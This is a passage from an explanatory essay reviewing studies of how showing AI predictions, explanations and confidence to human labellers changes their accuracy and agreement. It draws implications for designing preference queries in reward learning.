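People who saw more of the classifier's output agreed with it more often, but their labels weren't consistently more accurate. In the late stage, the explanation group agreed with the classifier 12 percentage points more often than the profile-only group but was less than 1 point more accurate. The cases in this stage were hard for everyone because the classifier had already learned the easy ones and was selecting the rest for labeling.

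The averages hide a difference between participants who knew the task well and those who didn't. Ghai and colleagues measured knowledge by how many of 20 practice cases each person got right. People who had done well in practice gave better labels when they saw an explanation with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone, while people who had done badly gave worse labels (p = 0.03). When the less knowledgeable participants saw an explanation, more of their agreements were with wrong predictions (p = 0.05). The researchers had expected explanations to help these people most.

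That pattern is plausible, since people who know the subject can spot a bad reason, while others may find it convincing. But the evidence for it comes from about six people in each half of each group. The researchers also began with many possible interactions and dropped those that weren't significant, so the remaining p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Explanations affected trust differently, making people less willing to trust the early classifier and more willing to trust the late one, which matches how good the two classifiers were (p = 0.03 for the interaction). Seeing predictions alone didn't have this effect. So a group can have a sensible opinion of a system while some of its members still accept too many of its mistakes, and a trust questionnaire wouldn't detect this.

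Reading the explanations also took effort. Average workload for the early classifier was 2.1 out of 5 with the profile only, 2.7 with a prediction and 3.0 with an explanation, and the figures for the late classifier were similar. The increase from the explanation was clear only among people with some experience of AI, who may have examined the explanations more carefully. People who don't enjoy demanding mental work found labelling less satisfying with explanations.

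None of this measurably harmed the classifier. After 20 labels, the early version was 64% to 67% accurate in all three groups, and the late version was about 80% accurate. That is only mildly reassuring, because 20 labels can't change a classifier much when it has already learned from 200 correct ones.

The explanations did produce information that labels can't carry. Participants rated the classifier's reasons higher when its prediction was correct than when it was wrong (p < 0.01). In 81 comments, they objected to the weight of a specific feature, such as "Too much weight put into being married". Participants who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the person's job. A preference system could collect similar objections to a displayed reward, such as "coins shouldn't count that much", and record them separately from the choice between clips. The researchers suggest hiding the model's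 verdict and showing only some of its reasons, or asking for the person's judgement first.

### Checking facts with a verdict or with evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which varied what people saw alongside the verdict. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled the sentences, and their labels served as the correct answers. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

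Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant could still help people on sentences where it was less accurate than they were.

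They then divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Figures marked "about" are converted from published regression coefficients.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
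| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 45% |

The displays with reasoning and a verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Quotations and search results alone raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). They helped significantly when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

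Part of the reason may be that the assistant can reach a wrong verdict even when its evidence is good. It copied its quotations word for word from web pages, so a participant could read one and reach a different conclusion, but fewer did so when they could also see the verdict. Search results without the selected quotations had no clear effect in either direction, perhaps because people ignored them.

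Showing people the AI's confidence didn't prevent wrong verdicts from lowering their accuracy. The AI had low confidence on all 280 sentences, and the screen gave that confidence as a percentage. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw only the verdict and its confidence were still significantly less accurate than unaided people (p = 0.042). The coefficient implies a fall in accuracy from 61.5% to about 53%. A verdict on its own also seemed to lower accuracy in those cases, but not significantly.

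Warnings weren't enough either. The tutorial told participants that the assistant made mistakes, and the screen repeated the warning beside the assistant's output. In a follow-up, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. The bonus raised unaided participants' accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so people could do better when they tried harder. Participants who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided participants with the same bonus (p < 0.001).

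Another group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict. This debate format prevented over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group's. Participants had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and the AI hadn't been trained to argue for a given side. A preference query could also present a case for each clip, but these results suggest that arguing both sides wouldn't be enough to make it useful.

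The best display also depends on how often the system is right. Based on the figures in the table, showing reasoning and verdicts would give higher overall accuracy than showing quotations if the AI were right more than about three quarters of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people with any kind of assistance, so there was less reason to ask a person. Preference systems that ask people about the pairs their reward models disagree on are choosing cases like the 280 difficult sentences.

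The result changed again in a later round, when many participants had done similar work before. Their unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full display with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). A display that helps newcomers could therefore lower their accuracy as they learn the task, which matters for preference learning because the same person may answer hundreds of queries.

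### Suggestions for labels with no answer key

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) examines a task where people can reasonably disagree. Participants read excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a language model. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

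Without suggestions, these majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and on 28% to 38% with them. This is the shared shift from the illustration, and taking a majority of five didn't remove it. The higher agreement would look like a sign of better data.

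Participants who saw suggestions also felt more confident, although they didn't work faster. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

Some of the shift may have been an improvement. It's easy to overlook a theme when there are 20, and a suggestion could remind someone of one that applies. The theme "Basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts when people worked without suggestions and in 19 when they saw a list of suggested themes. The people who worked alone may have missed the theme in some excerpts, or GPT-4 may have used it more loosely than people do. The experiment had no answer key, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

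The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its themes against the majority labels using F1, a measure that penalises missing and extra labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4's output was the same in both comparisons, but its average score was 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

A reward model could seem more accurate than it is in the same way. In the earlier illustration, the display implies that people will choose clip B. Unaided people choose B 27% of the time, but people who see the display choose it 55% of the time. If researchers test the reward model on the second group's answers, its accuracy on this pair appears to double before it has learned anything. To avoid this, they need to test it on answers from people who haven't seen its estimates.

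In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that this problem compounds when people's corrected verdicts are used to train or calibrate an AI judge. Dietz proposes letting people decide what matters and using the language model only to match statements that mean the same thing.

### Help for people choosing between two answers

Chatbot developers also use preference queries, but with two written answers instead of two clips. *DxHF* (2025) presents an interface that breaks each answer into a list of claims and makes the less relevant ones less prominent. In an online study with 160 people, the interface improved feedback accuracy by 6.4% (p < 0.01) among those who were unsure which answer was better.

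The screen helped people without showing them a verdict, which fits what Jain and colleagues found for quotations. It isn't entirely neutral, though, because fading a claim suggests that it matters less. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the more popular answer in HH-RLHF, an existing collection of people's preferences, so an unusual but sincere preference would count as an error.

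*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a benefit from more direct help. It compared several ways of relabelling preference data that people had already verified. People without language-model tools matched the existing labels 81% of the time on objective tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and 76% of the time on subjective ones. Combining people with language models raised agreement to 87% on objective tasks, where a tool can check the answer, but only to 77% on subjective ones, where the choice is a matter of taste.

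Adding retrieved examples raised the figures further, to 93% and 84%, so assistance can make labelling more consistent with the project's own standard. The comparison doesn't show that this standard matches what people would want if they judged alone, and on subjective tasks the two could easily differ.

### What carries over to state values

Showing a state value is similar to showing a verdict with few or no reasons. The closest condition in Jain and colleagues' study showed a verdict with a confidence figure, which moderately reduced accuracy when the verdict was wrong. The evidence that a verdict alone does harm is weaker. A value with a heat map or reward bars is closer to the displays with reasoning, which reduced accuracy much more when the verdict was wrong. None of these studies used clips or state values, so the effect sizes may not transfer, but people seem to rely on wrong verdicts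 often enough that designers should expect some reliance.

Researchers could measure when fact-checkers and income labellers were wrong. In a judgement about clips, only the forecast can be checked this way, because a simulator can show how many moves the agent will need to reach the goal.

The rest of the judgement has no such check. Suppose two people agree that the robot will pass 10 centimetres from the laptop, and one of them minds. A display that makes her mind less hasn't corrected an error. Jain and colleagues note that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, because their preferences are what the system is trying to measure. So the usual reason to defer to a more accurate adviser doesn't apply to this part of the judgement, however good the critic is.

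She may not have had a settled preference in the first place. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for one, using whatever cues are at hand. They also found systematic inconsistency in two sets of feedback on chatbots. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful.

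For someone like this, the illustration's "own difference of 1" may not exist before the query, in which case a displayed value would help to create her preference instead of distorting it. The display could still do harm, because the algorithm would record the system's estimate as something learned from her. But her unaided answers might not be genuine either, since the order of the clips or the wording of the question could have shaped them.

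Researchers can measure how much a display changes people's judgements by comparing people who see it with people who don't, even when the researchers can't tell whether the change is an improvement.

The counterpart of a quotation would be something the viewer can inspect, such as a replay of what happens after the clip or the measured distance to the laptop. The system would still choose what to show, and a misleading selection could steer people even if it showed no verdict. Jain and colleagues' participants coped well with quotations that an AI had selected, but they could also search the web, whereas someone watching a simulated robot usually has no independent source.

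### Asking first

A system could also ask for the person's choice first, then show the value and let them revise. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. For preference queries, this order also produces two answers. The algorithm can learn from the first, and the difference between them measures the display's influence.

Revised answers could still be useful if people say why they changed their minds. "I hadn't seen the wall" suggests that the display corrected the person's prediction of what would happen, so the second answer is probably better. Someone who says "The number was higher" may only be following the system's verdict, which is a reason to keep their first answer. However, people can't always identify what influenced them, and some will stick with their first choice to appear consistent.

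You can also combine the two opinions without showing either side the other's. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and used people's majority vote on the rest. This was right 89.3% of the time with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items.

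A preference system already combines opinions when it fits the reward model to new and old answers together, so the person doesn't have to combine them too.

Asking first doesn't stop earlier displays from influencing the answer, though. After 20 displays that rate coins at 3, a participant will know the system's value for coins and may apply it to the next pair before any number appears. A group that never sees the values would give a cleaner comparison. Asking twice also takes longer, and contractors who normally answer in three to five seconds may start giving careless first answers if they know the useful information comes afterwards.
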